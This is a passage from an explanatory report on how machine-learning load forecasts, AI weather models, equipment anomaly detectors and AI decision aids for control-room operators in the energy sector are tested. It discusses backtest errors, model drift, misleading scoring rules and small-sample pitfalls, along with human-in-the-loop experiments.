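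Hong and Lee report average errors alongside the errors in the most extreme 1 per cent of hours. The table gives their results for one model, S-Mamba, when forecasting the next 24 hours. In half a per cent of hours, or about 44 a year, the forecast was too low by at least the amount in the third column. In another half a per cent, it was too high by at least the amount in the last column.

| Grid | Average error | Worst 0.5% of hours, too low | Worst 0.5% of hours, too high |
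|---|---|---|---|
| Central US (MISO) | 2.33% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Mid-Atlantic (PJM) | 2.97% | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| California | 3.17% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| Texas (ERCOT) | 3.17% | 11.0% | 17.2% |
| New York | 4.25% | 13.9% | 24.6% |
| New England | 5.95% | 17.5% | 36.2% |

The shortfalls in the third column are about three to four times the average error. A model with a lower average error can still have larger shortfalls. For Texas, PatchTST had an average error of 2.85 per cent and S-Mamba 3.17 per cent, but the threshold for the worst low forecasts was 12.0 per cent for PatchTST and 11.0 per cent for S-Mamba. The difference between the thresholds is small, and Hong and Lee trained each model only once, so another run might reverse it.

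These models had no weather data. When Hong and Lee added observed weather in a separate test, the average error and the range of extreme errors shrank, most of all in places such as Texas and New England where weather strongly affects demand. They did not separate peak hours from the rest, so some of the worst errors may have occurred on mild nights with plenty of spare capacity.

Operators' own forecasts are more accurate. Hong and Lee quote published day-ahead errors of about 1.9 per cent for PJM, 2.1 per cent for New England and 2.7 per cent for Texas. They attribute the greater accuracy partly to weather forecasts, frequent retraining and corrections by human analysts. Because the published figures reflect the work of both models and people, they cannot show how much of the accuracy is due to machine learning.

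PJM, the grid operator for an area from Chicago to the mid-Atlantic coast, publishes its forecast errors every month. In its *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026), the average error over all hours from December 2025 to June 2026 was lowest in May, at 1.34 per cent, and highest in December, at 1.78 per cent. Errors at the daily peak were usually similar, but in June the peak error was 2.09 per cent and the all-hours error was 1.63 per cent.

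On eight days that June, PJM's forecast from 18:00 the day before missed the peak by more than 3 per cent. The largest errors were an overestimate of 7.47 per cent on 18 June, when the weather was much cooler than expected, and an underestimate of 6.00 per cent on 10 June, when early heat and later thunderstorms brought the peak forward. If the monthly figure is a plain average of the daily ones, those eight days account for 60 per cent of the total peak error, and the other 22 days had an average error of 1.1 per cent. A forecast can also be accurate on average over a day but poor at the peak, as on 2 June, when it was 0.41 per cent too low over the whole day and 3.17 per cent too low at the peak.

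Winter Storm Fern, in late January 2026, caused a larger forecast error. According to Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, PJM expected demand to pass its winter record of 147,000 MW, but demand stayed below 140,000 MW. The error was at least 5 per cent, though part of it may come from forecasts made several days ahead. Possible explanations from PJM included temperatures well above the forecast and building closures. The average peak error for the month was still 1.87 per cent, according to Smith and Kimmel.

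### AI weather models in record heat, cold and wind

PJM attributed most of its large errors in June to the weather forecast, so better weather models could help more than better demand models. Wind power forecasts depend even more on the weather forecast. Below a turbine's maximum output, power rises roughly with the cube of wind speed, so a wind forecast that is 10 per cent too high can make the power forecast 33 per cent too high.

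Traditional weather models solve physics equations on a supercomputer, while AI weather models learn from decades of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI system alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. Kocsis and Baran (2026) say in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* that the AI system produces forecasts ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

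Researchers disagree about whether these models can forecast unprecedented weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. It defined a record as a value beyond anything seen in the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the years covered by the AI models' training data. The test year, 2020, contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

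Most of the AI models had lower errors than the physics model over all hours, but the physics model was better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast horizon. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Either mistake would make a demand forecast too low, because customers would use more air conditioning or heating than expected. The AI models also tended to miss the same events, so averaging several of them would give limited protection.

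Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the comparison was unfair. Developers train AI models that give a single forecast to minimise squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, such a model should forecast 39°C. A single run of a physics model gives one possible outcome, perhaps 42°C, and will look better on the days when the record is broken. Picking out those days afterwards also favours any model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this last objection and repeated the test on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record. The physics model still did better.

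Wessel and colleagues compared probabilistic forecasts for every day in 2022, scoring them against heat thresholds fixed in advance. The table uses ECMWF's uncorrected physics-based forecasts as the baseline for two AI models and for the same physics-based forecasts after a standard statistical correction.

| Forecast | Improvement in overall score (CRPS), 3 days ahead | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 3 days ahead | Heat records above the entire forecast range |
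|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| Physics, uncorrected | – | – | 39–45% |

The AI models kept their advantage in record heat. Heat records occurred 48 per cent more often than the uncorrected physics forecasts predicted, but about as often as WeatherNext2 predicted. However, the simple statistical correction reduced the share of missed records as much as AI did. An operator who already applies this correction to physics-based forecasts would gain less from switching to AI than the comparison with uncorrected forecasts suggests.

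The study by Wessel and colleagues is more relevant to scheduling than Zhang and colleagues' study, because operators need the probability of extreme demand as well as a best guess. But it covers only heat in a single year. No comparable study addresses Zhang and colleagues' findings on cold and wind, which drive winter peaks and wind output. According to Physics World, Zhang's team has also begun to test probabilistic models.

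### Drift during the 2020 lockdowns

Even a model that passes a careful backtest can lose accuracy when customers change their habits. This happened in France in March 2020, when the government closed non-essential businesses and told people to stay at home. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied the type of model that the utility EDF relied on most, a generalised additive model, which adds up separate curves for influences such as temperature and time of year.

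| Model | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Continuously updated | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Updated, with a break set at 16 March | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The original model's average error more than tripled within a month, and EDF's experts had to correct its forecasts by hand. The updated versions used a Kalman filter, which adjusts the weight of each influence after every new observation. Updating alone removed about a third of the increase in error. Obst and colleagues achieved another large improvement by marking 16 March as a break, which let the model change much faster from that day.

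Human judgement also helped to improve the combined forecast. Weekday demand had begun to look like Saturday demand, so the researchers added a forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. By itself it had an error of 6.09 per cent in the first month, but it was too low where the other forecasts were too high, so including it cut the combined error from 3.01 to 2.54 per cent.

They also used data from Italy, where lockdown had begun a week earlier. On the first two days of the French lockdown, this reduced the root mean square error from 3,005 to 1,984 MW. Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and the forecast based on Italy alone became worse than the original model. All these tests used actual temperatures, so the errors in operation would have been somewhat larger.

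Going back to the pre-lockdown model after restrictions ended would not always have worked. In *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that demand in a group of Melbourne buildings did not fully return to its earlier pattern.

### Drift from rooftop solar and data centres

The changes now under way are slower and have no clear starting date. Rooftop solar panels reduce the demand that grid operators see by an amount that depends on sunshine. Suppose a region had 5,000 MW of panels when a model was trained and has 7,000 MW now. If panels produce 70 per cent of their capacity on a sunny midday and 10 per cent on an overcast one, the model's forecast will be 1,400 MW too high in sunshine and 200 MW too high under cloud. Subtracting the average error of 800 MW would leave it 600 MW too high on sunny days and 600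 MW too low on cloudy ones. The model has to learn the new relation between sunshine and demand from recent data on both kinds of day.

Regular retraining helps with such changes. Hertel and colleagues found that a Transformer retrained every month had lower errors than one retrained once a year, both for the Baden-Württemberg grid and for the local feeders, where customers' solar panels strongly affect demand. Retraining still takes time to catch up with a sudden change, and it cannot supply examples of rare weather. PJM's review of a cold spell in December 2025, *Cold Weather Operations* (2026), lists demand modelling for the first cold weather of the season among the challenges.

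Data centres add demand in large steps as new sites connect. In January 2026 PJM expected its summer peak to grow by 3.6 per cent a year over the next decade, compared with 0.3 per cent in its 2021 forecast (Behr, 2026, *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*). These are planning forecasts. A day-ahead model that takes recent demand as an input will pick up most of the growth, but it will be slower to learn how the new sites behave on an exceptionally hot day or when prices rise. ERCOT already uses a separate machine-learning tool to forecast large loads that can change their consumption.

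The outdated model forecast too much demand during the French lockdown, but a model that lags behind data-centre growth will forecast too little, which is more dangerous.

### Conditions and decisions outside the data

A backtest cannot measure a model's accuracy in weather that has never occurred. Engineers can raise the temperature in the input data beyond the record and check whether the forecast responds sensibly, but they have no actual demand to compare it with. They can also predict some weaknesses from a model's design. For example, if 40°C was the highest temperature in the training data, a model built from decision trees will forecast the same demand at 45°C as at 40°C, all else being equal.

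A backtest also leaves out what operators do with a forecast. During Winter Storm Fern, PJM scheduled power stations early because it was unsure of supply, and it saved oil for the peaks it expected, according to Monitoring Analytics. An error measure would record only the difference between forecast and actual demand, not the cost of those precautions or their value if the forecast had been right. To learn how operators respond, researchers need experiments or records of real emergencies such as Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

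An accurate peak forecast does not guarantee enough supply, so a test that scores only peak demand can count a day with a shortage as a success. On 29 June 2026, PJM's peak forecast was within 3 per cent of the actual peak, but between 19:59 and 20:20 the operator approved five shortage cases, which signal that reserve is too low. Smith and Kimmel cite a congested part of the grid and solar output that fell faster than steam plants could increase theirs.

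## Tests of equipment-failure and anomaly-detection models

Engineers have far fewer outcomes to count when they test a failure model than when they test a demand model. Each year provides 8,760 hours of actual demand, but a wind-farm owner may see only a handful of serious failures in that time. Engineers also have to measure how much warning each failure alert gave.

### How a normal-behaviour model raises an alert

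A normal-behaviour model is an anomaly detector that learns only from a machine's healthy readings. Engineers therefore need examples of failures to test it, but not to train it. Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, used one to monitor the units that transfer heat from a district's hot-water network to individual buildings. It works in five steps:

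1. Learn the expected readings. An autoencoder trains on up to two years of temperatures, flows and control settings, recorded every ten minutes. The researchers first remove the periods around known faults.
2. Compute the gap. The autoencoder turns each new set of readings x into a reconstruction x̃, and the software combines the differences into one score. One option is the root mean square error. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, √[(x̃ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x̃ − x)], where the matrix Σ describes how the errors of different sensors normally vary together. An unusual combination of errors then raises the score even if each error is small.
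3. Set a threshold. Roelofs and colleagues used the 99th percentile of the scores in the training data. One healthy reading in 100 exceeds it, or about 1.4 a day for each substation.
4. Require persistence. A counter rises by one for each reading above the threshold and falls by one for each reading below it. It pauses during maintenance.
5. Raise an alert when the counter reaches a set value. For one version of the model, the best value was 12 for one manufacturer's substations, which takes at least two hours, and 19 for the other's.

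The software then searches for the smallest correction that would make the readings look normal, and lists the three sensors that need the most correction. In one case, a customer had no hot water because someone had left a controller in night mode. The counter had started rising about 24 hours before the customer called, and the top-ranked reading was the hot-water temperature setting, which had dropped from 65°C to 10°C.

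A persistence rule removes false alarms but also some real ones. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) measured this trade-off on graphics processors in computing clusters, not on energy equipment. For one type of fault, dropping the rule raised recall, the share of real faults that the model catches, from 42 to 69 per cent. The published scores imply that precision fell from about 61 to 29 per cent.

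### Models that estimate remaining life

An alert from a normal-behaviour model indicates that something has changed, but not when the machine will fail. Other models estimate a machine's remaining useful life, which *SurvCF(t)* (2026) defines as how much longer the machine can run before it reaches a failure threshold or needs maintenance.

These models need examples of failures to learn from. If a pump failed on day 400, engineers can label its day-300 readings "100 days left". If a crew replaced the pump on day 300 while it still worked, the engineers know only that it would have lasted longer. Such a record is "censored". *SurvCF(t)* notes that most maintenance datasets are heavily censored and include few machines that ran to failure. Survival models can still use a censored record as evidence that the pump lasted at least 300 days. But the standard versions assume that the crew's decision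 was unrelated to the pump's hidden condition, whereas crews tend to replace the pumps that look worst.

The error in days is a poor measure of the value of a model that predicts when equipment will fail, because a late prediction can cost far more than an early one. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) scores models by the maintenance costs that result from following them. Suppose a part would last 1,000 days, a planned replacement costs $20,000 and a breakdown costs $100,000. Replacing the part 100 days early costs about $22 per day of use, compared with $20 for perfect timing. Planning the replacement one day too late costs $100 per day of use, because the part has already failed.

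### Wind turbines

Much of the public evidence on turbines comes from a benchmark in *CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024). It was built from 89 years of ten-minute records from 36 turbines at one onshore wind farm in Portugal and two offshore farms in Germany. Each of the 95 test cases contains a year of training data and then 4 to 98 days of data that the model has to check for anomalies. A fault followed in 44 cases, and the turbine was healthy in the other 51.

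The benchmark's score has four parts:

- coverage: how closely the flagged readings match the period leading up to a fault
- accuracy: the share of readings in healthy cases that the model correctly leaves unflagged
- reliability: how well the model separates faulty from healthy cases, counting an alarm only when the counter reaches 72, which takes at least 12 hours
- earliness: how many readings the model flags before the fault, with more weight on the early ones

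The total is (coverage + earliness + reliability + 2 × accuracy) / 5. A model that detects nothing scores zero, and one with an accuracy below 0.5 scores only its accuracy. With TP for detected faults, FN for missed faults and FP for false alarms, reliability is

F₀.₅ = 1.25 TP / (1.25 TP + 0.25 FN + FP),

so a false alarm counts four times as much as a missed fault. The score ignores readings taken while the turbine's own status signal already shows an abnormal state, because the operator knows about those. A model therefore earns credit only for detecting what existing systems had not yet reported.

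Gück and colleagues' autoencoder scored 0.66, while a program that flagged readings at random scored 0.5. The autoencoder rarely flagged healthy turbines but missed many of the abnormal readings.

In *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) ran a stricter test on a newer version of the data. They chose their method and its settings using 23 turbines, then tested it on 13 others, which had 18 faults and 19 healthy cases. Their main method was principal component analysis (PCA), a conventional statistical technique that, like an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs the readings. They set its alert threshold using healthy data from a later period than the data they fitted it to. They compared it with isolation forests, which split the data at random and flag readings that take few splits to separate from the rest.

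| Method | Faults detected (of 18) | Healthy cases with a false alarm (of 19) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, main method | 5 | 4 | 0.51 |
| Average of the three largest sensor deviations | 7 | 4 | 0.54 |
| PCA, thresholds adjusted for wind and power | 8 | 8 | 0.52 |
| Isolation forest, tuned | 12 | 9 | 0.54 |
| Isolation forest, original settings | 13 | 17 | 0.25 |
| Temperature and power models | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

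The tuned isolation forest and the main method have similar total scores, but the isolation forest caught more than twice as many faults and raised more than twice as many false alarms. About two thirds of the main method's total comes from its accuracy on healthy turbines. An owner who can check an alert cheaply from the office would probably prefer the isolation forest, while one who has to send a boat to an offshore turbine might not.

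The main method first flagged faults a median of 18 days in advance, based on five faults. This lead time is counted from the first abnormal reading, but an operator would receive an alarm only after abnormal readings had persisted for at least 12 hours. The median was 15 days at one German farm, and the only fault at the other was flagged 58 days in advance.

### District heating substations

Roelofs and colleagues tested their model on data from 93 substations run by one utility. They used 55 faults that customers had reported and service staff had confirmed, and 65 periods of normal operation. The version they judged best detected 60 per cent of the faults before customers reported them, by an average of 3.9 days. Its precision was 92 per cent.

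The detector's precision would be much lower in daily use, as Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge, because nearly half of their test cases were faults. The published figures imply about three false alarms in 65 healthy weeks. The substations averaged 1.5 fault reports a year, and at that rate its precision would be below 30 per cent.

The 60 per cent figure also excludes faults that the researchers considered unsuitable for early detection. They removed 18 of the 73 confirmed reports, including repeat reports, battery replacements and faults in the building's own heating. The model detected about 45 per cent of the original 73.

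A version that also used the day of the year scored better, catching 75 per cent of faults 5.1 days ahead. Roelofs and colleagues distrust this result. For one manufacturer, the model had an average of 310 days of training data before a fault but 704 days before a healthy period. Less than a year of data does not cover every season, so a change in the weather probably triggered some of the model's correct alarms.

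### Nuclear cooling water and transformers

Two nuclear projects have focused on the circulating water system, which cools the condensers that turn exhaust steam back into water. PKMJ Technical Services' *Integrated Risk-Informed Condition Based Maintenance Capability and Automated Platform* describes this system as not safety-related but important for power output. It is a sensible place for a pilot because a missed fault is more likely to reduce the plant's output than to endanger the plant.

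In the United States, Idaho National Laboratory developed diagnostic software called VIPER with the utility PSEG, using cooling-water data from two plant sites. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Users choose one of several trained models or combine the models' votes. For a diagnosis such as fouling, the software shows which readings led to it, how they compare with past values, and what the operating log recorded at the time. Users can also ask language models questions about the results.

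Walker and colleagues aimed mainly to make the diagnoses understandable and trustworthy. They demonstrated the software on four scenarios in which the true condition was known, far too few to estimate a detection or false alarm rate. They expect predictive maintenance to reduce costs and unplanned downtime, but they did not measure these savings.

Godbole, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Condition-Based Maintenance of a Circulating Water System*, studied a Canadian plant with Ontario Power Generation. Their algorithm groups readings that lie close together and treats isolated ones as anomalies. The cooling water's temperature changes with the seasons, so they first estimated and subtracted the environment's effect on each reading. They report that the algorithm captured all the anomalies visible in the data, but many of these were outages or planned maintenance. Detecting such events would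 earn no credit on the turbine benchmark, because staff had scheduled them. Godbole and colleagues also matched anomalies with work orders and operator logs, which can help engineers distinguish a pump that is wearing out from one that someone switched off.

The review *Power Transformer Health Index and Life Span Assessment* (2025) calls machine learning a superior choice for modern power systems. But it lists scarce failure data, imbalanced datasets, differences between transformers and the difficulty of assessing them in the field as unsolved problems. These problems make the claim of superiority hard to test. A utility considering a model for its transformers should ask the supplier how many transformers in the test failed, and how long before each failure the model raised an alert.

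### Why small numbers of failures mislead

With only 18 faults, chance has a large effect on the result. Liu and colleagues' main method caught 5 of them, or 28 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 53 per cent. At the Portuguese farm it caught none of five faults. A detector that catches half of all faults would miss all five about once in 32 attempts. Faults on the same turbine may also resemble each other, in which case these 18 provide less evidence than 18 independent faults would.

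When failures are scarce, researchers may also be tempted to use the same ones for tuning and testing. Roelofs and colleagues did so because several types of fault occurred only once, and they warn that their model may fit those cases too closely. They limited the risk by using the same settings for all substations from one manufacturer.

### Scoring rules that reward random guesses

Many studies report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

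F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Many studies apply a rule called point adjustment before calculating a detector's score. If the detector flags even one reading during a fault, the rule counts every reading in that fault as detected.

Suppose a test contains 10,000 readings, and 500 consecutive ones come from a developing fault. A program that flags 1 per cent of readings at random will flag about 5 during the fault and 95 outside it. Its precision is 5 per cent, its recall is 1 per cent and its F1 is 0.02. The chance that it flags at least one of the 500 is over 99 per cent, and if it does, point adjustment counts all 500 as detected. Recall becomes 100 per cent, precision 84 per cent and F1 0.91. Longer faults raise the random program's adjusted F1 further.

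*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random scores can match the best published detectors under this rule. Researchers have since proposed replacement rules, which Lyu (2026) tested in *Did We Actually Fix It?* on 250 data series, most of them unrelated to energy. Given a single attempt, a random detector came within 10 per cent of the best real detector in at most 11 per cent of the series under any of the new rules.

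The result changed when Lyu kept only the best of several random attempts, much as a researcher might train a model repeatedly and report the best run. The best of 41 random attempts looked competitive in 98 per cent of the series under a scoring rule that gives credit for near misses, but in 8 per cent under a rule based on precision and recall at all possible thresholds. A buyer should therefore ask how many runs were made to get a published score.

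The design of a test can also produce the warning times it reports. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) re-examined a test on bearings that were not part of energy equipment. The original analysis had used the first 20 per cent of each bearing's life as its example of normal behaviour, although nobody knows in advance how long a bearing will last. Fifteen of the 17 warnings came within one minute of the end of that period. With a fixed period, the AI model gave useful warnings for six of nine bearings, with a median warning time of 1.5 minutes. A conventional method did so for all nine, with a median of 74 minutes.

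### Repairs that hide the outcome

Suppose a model raises 20 alerts and the company replaces all 20 parts. Eight of the parts would otherwise have failed, so the true precision is 40 per cent, but the company records 20 replacements and no breakdowns. An analyst who counts every replacement as a correct alert will calculate a precision of 100 per cent, while one who counts only breakdowns will calculate zero.

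Repair logs have other gaps. *Filtering Misleading Repair Log Labels to Improve Predictive Maintenance Models* (del Moral, Nowaczyk and Pashami, 2022) uses logs of 275 maintenance events on 67 hospital sterilisers. The logs gave the date of each replacement, but not whether the part had failed, when the fault began or whether the new part solved the problem. A technician might have replaced a healthy part as a precaution or after a wrong diagnosis. A model trained on such logs may therefore learn to predict replacements rather than failures.

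The researchers kept only the replacements that a model could predict using the sensor data that preceded other replacements. This removes many misleading records, but it may also discard real failures with unusual symptoms.

*Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) uses data from other machines to estimate what would have happened to each machine with more maintenance or with less. The estimate is reliable only if the machines being compared are similar in the ways that affect failure. For example, if crews service machines more often because they sound rough, and the data do not record the noise, maintenance will appear to cause failures.

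Tests on old records avoid part of the problem, because no one acted on the new model's alerts. But the records still lack the failures that staff prevented at the time for other reasons. When a company acts on alerts, its engineers can check each part they remove against a standard for damage that they set beforehand. This shows whether the part was damaged, but not always how long it would have lasted.

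### Sensor faults, operating modes and new sites

A faulty sensor can produce readings that resemble those from a failing machine. The data from the two German wind farms contain zeros wherever a reading was missing, so a lost connection could look like a sudden drop to 0°C. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) systematically tests forecasting models on data with eight kinds of fault in the values, timing or availability of readings, and compares the models by their worst result. The data include readings from a wind turbine and a transformer. The same kind of test would suit anomaly detectors that compare a forecast with the actual reading.

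If a fault exists from the start, the model learns it as normal. Roelofs and colleagues give the examples of a wrongly configured controller and an outdoor thermometer in the wrong place. Checks at installation are better than anomaly detection at catching these faults.

*Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) describes several patterns in turbine data that look abnormal but may have ordinary causes. A turbine may produce nothing in a good wind because the operator has scheduled downtime, or it may run below full power for long periods. In very strong winds, it turns its blades to reduce the load on them. Status signals can help a model exclude such periods, but at the German farms the signals were sometimes inconsistent because a brief communication error could prevent the system from recording a change.

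Another option is to adjust the threshold to the operating conditions. When Liu and colleagues set separate thresholds for different combinations of wind speed and power, PCA caught eight faults instead of five, but false alarms rose from four to eight.

Results at one site do not reliably predict results at another. At the Portuguese farm, Liu and colleagues' main method correctly left 99.9 per cent of healthy readings unflagged, but the threshold that limited false alarms also suppressed every alarm for a real fault. At one German farm, the method detected 4 of 11 faults and raised 4 false alarms. Roelofs and colleagues' basic model detected 66 per cent of the faults in one manufacturer's substations and 35 per cent in the other's, where the records were much shorter.

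Even in these tests, each machine had a model trained on its own past data, which a new turbine would not have. In the bearing study, when the AI model's reference for normal behaviour came from outside the bearing's own record, the model raised false alarms on eight of nine bearings, and the average false alarm rate was 69 per cent.

General-purpose pretrained models sometimes work well for demand forecasts, but *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) found that one did poorly at detecting anomalies in a standard set of jet-engine data. On a measure that averages precision across alert thresholds, where 1 is perfect, it scored at most 0.36. An autoencoder fitted to the engine data scored at least 0.87, and a simple isolation forest scored nearly as high.

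### Comparison with simple thresholds and scheduled inspection

The strongest evidence for these models is that they gave warning before existing systems did. Every fault they caught in the turbine benchmark was caught before the turbine's own systems or the operator reported it, and every fault they caught in the substations was caught before a customer noticed it. Models that compare many readings can catch faults that fixed limits on single readings miss, if the faults develop slowly enough and affect something a sensor measures.

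There is much less evidence that the model has to be complex. In Liu and colleagues' test, the average of the three largest sensor deviations did at least as well as PCA, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In *Position*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that simple methods matched or beat leading neural networks on common anomaly-detection datasets. Replacing trained networks with linear approximations hardly changed performance. They recommend that every advanced detector at least beat a rule that flags any reading outside the range seen in normal operation.

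Engineering knowledge did not guarantee better results either. Liu and colleagues modelled how temperatures and power should respond to wind and load, but their models missed all 18 faults. The models may have been too crude, or may have treated slow deterioration as normal variation.

How these models compare with scheduled inspection remains largely untested. The turbine and substation studies used old records, so they cannot measure how many breakdowns, site visits or replacements a company would have avoided. Gück and colleagues suggest weighting faults by their repair cost but lacked cost data for the two German wind farms. To measure savings, a company would have to maintain some machines on the old schedule and similar ones in response to alerts, then compare breakdowns and costs between the two groups.

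Until then, adding a detector to the existing inspections is much easier to justify than replacing them with it. Adding one mainly takes up staff time on false alarms, while replacing the inspections exposes the company to any faults the detector misses. On Liu and colleagues' test turbines, the main method missed 13 of 18 faults.

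## Experiments with operators who use automated advice

Tests on recorded data measure what a detector flags, but not what people do after an alert, or after hours without one. To find out, researchers put people in front of a simulated grid or plant, give some of them an automated aid and compare their decisions with those of people who work without it. They look for four kinds of harm:

- following wrong advice, which is one form of automation bias
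- missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, which is another
- ignoring a correct alert after too many false ones
- taking over slowly when the aid fails, which is a sign of the out-of-the-loop problem

Very few experiments have tested professional energy operators using an AI aid. Most of the evidence on these harms comes from studies that used older automation, student participants, or both.

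### Grid engineers with an AI recommender

*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of ACAT, an early prototype, in a simulated control room with 16 operator consoles at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. ACAT is a neural network that recommends what to do when the energy management system calculates that losing a line or generator would overload other equipment. The only participant was a power-systems research engineer with control-room experience. He solved each scenario once with ACAT and once without it, on different days, in trials of about ten minutes.

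He was slightly faster without ACAT, although the difference could easily be due to chance. He often disregarded the recommendations and generally trusted the operating procedures and his own experience more. One reason was that ACAT identified equipment by number, whereas operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. Some recommendations also departed from normal operating practice. His heart rhythm suggested slightly more mental effort early in the trials with ACAT. Results from one participant cannot show whether such advice helps grid operators in general, but the trial revealed the naming problem, which tests on recorded data would not have found.

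PNNL's later experiments used operations engineers and a standard test grid with 118 connection points. Grid problems have many acceptable solutions, so the researchers needed a way to score each solution. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes two penalties. The system penalty adds up how far equipment is outside its limits, and the action penalty measures how much the operator changed to fix the problem, for instance by shifting generation from one power station to another.

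Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, report that engineers with an AI recommender matched or beat the action penalty of unaided engineers in 57 per cent of scenarios. In the other 43 per cent, they made larger changes with the recommender than without it. Engineers with the recommender beat the AI working alone in 83 per cent of scenarios. The engineers therefore seem to have contributed much more than the AI to their combined performance.

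Unfamiliar tools tend to do badly in short trials, whether or not they use AI. *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC* (Greitzer, Dauenhauer and colleagues, 2009) tested two conventional programs on seven power-system professionals in the same control room. One program displayed possible overloads graphically instead of in a table, and the other warned of unreliable measurements. Neither significantly improved overall performance. With seven people split between a test group and a control group, the study could have detected only a very large improvement, and Greitzer and colleagues also blame a lack of training with the tools. The results are therefore weak evidence for or against the tools.

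AI4REALNET, an EU research project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic control, may eventually provide better evidence from European grid operators. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that by September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload, but the summary includes no results from operators. Dutch control-room staff have given high usability ratings to GridOptions, a working tool that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines, but these ratings do not measure whether decisions improved.

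*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action takes to work. Grid engineers now explore solutions by hand and check them in a simulator. A good outcome measure for an experiment would be how often they settle on a workable solution before the last time to decide, with and without AI advice.

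### An AI aid in a simulated chemical plant

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. One group worked with on-screen procedures, and the other also had an AI aid.

The aid used a probabilistic model of the plant to identify the fault and a range of suitable settings. A second program, trained by trial and error, picked an exact value. When the automatic pressure control on a tank failed, for example, the model recommended a manual nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second program chose 5.6. In another scenario, the model first identified the wrong component as the fault, then changed its diagnosis ten seconds later because the readings still did not fit the first one.

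| Measure | Group with the AI aid, compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Speed in the two tank-pressure scenarios | Faster |
| Speed in the reactor-temperature scenario | No significant difference |
| Answers to questions about the plant during the task | Worse |
| Participants' own ratings of their awareness | No significant difference |
| Overall workload rating | No significant difference |
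| Frustration | Lower |
| Heart rate | Lower, but only borderline significant |

The gain in speed is the clearest evidence that an AI aid can help someone in a control room. Mietkiewicz and colleagues discuss two earlier studies with similar results, in which rule-based software for nuclear plants shortened response or decision times and reduced workload. Neither study measured awareness. The evidence that the chemical-plant aid reduced workload is weaker, because it comes from the frustration ratings and heart-rate data, while the overall workload scores did not differ significantly.

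Participants with the aid knew less about what was happening in the plant, although they did not rate their own awareness significantly lower. Companies should therefore be cautious about relying on operators' own reports of whether a tool has affected their awareness. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants knew less because they relied too much on the aid. Another possible explanation is that people who solve a problem sooner spend less time studying it. Lower awareness would matter most if the aid failed, but the experiment could not test this because the aid always arrived at a workable procedure in these scenarios.

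The two groups were part of an experiment with 92 participants in four groups. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* that the other two groups used paper procedures, one with colours showing which alarms were most urgent and one without. The group with colour-coded alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups, including the one with AI, rated theirs.

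In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, also from 2024, Amazu and colleagues report observing during the sessions that several participants did not notice the AI's suggestions at first. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure in full. Others tried to follow both, thought that the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI.

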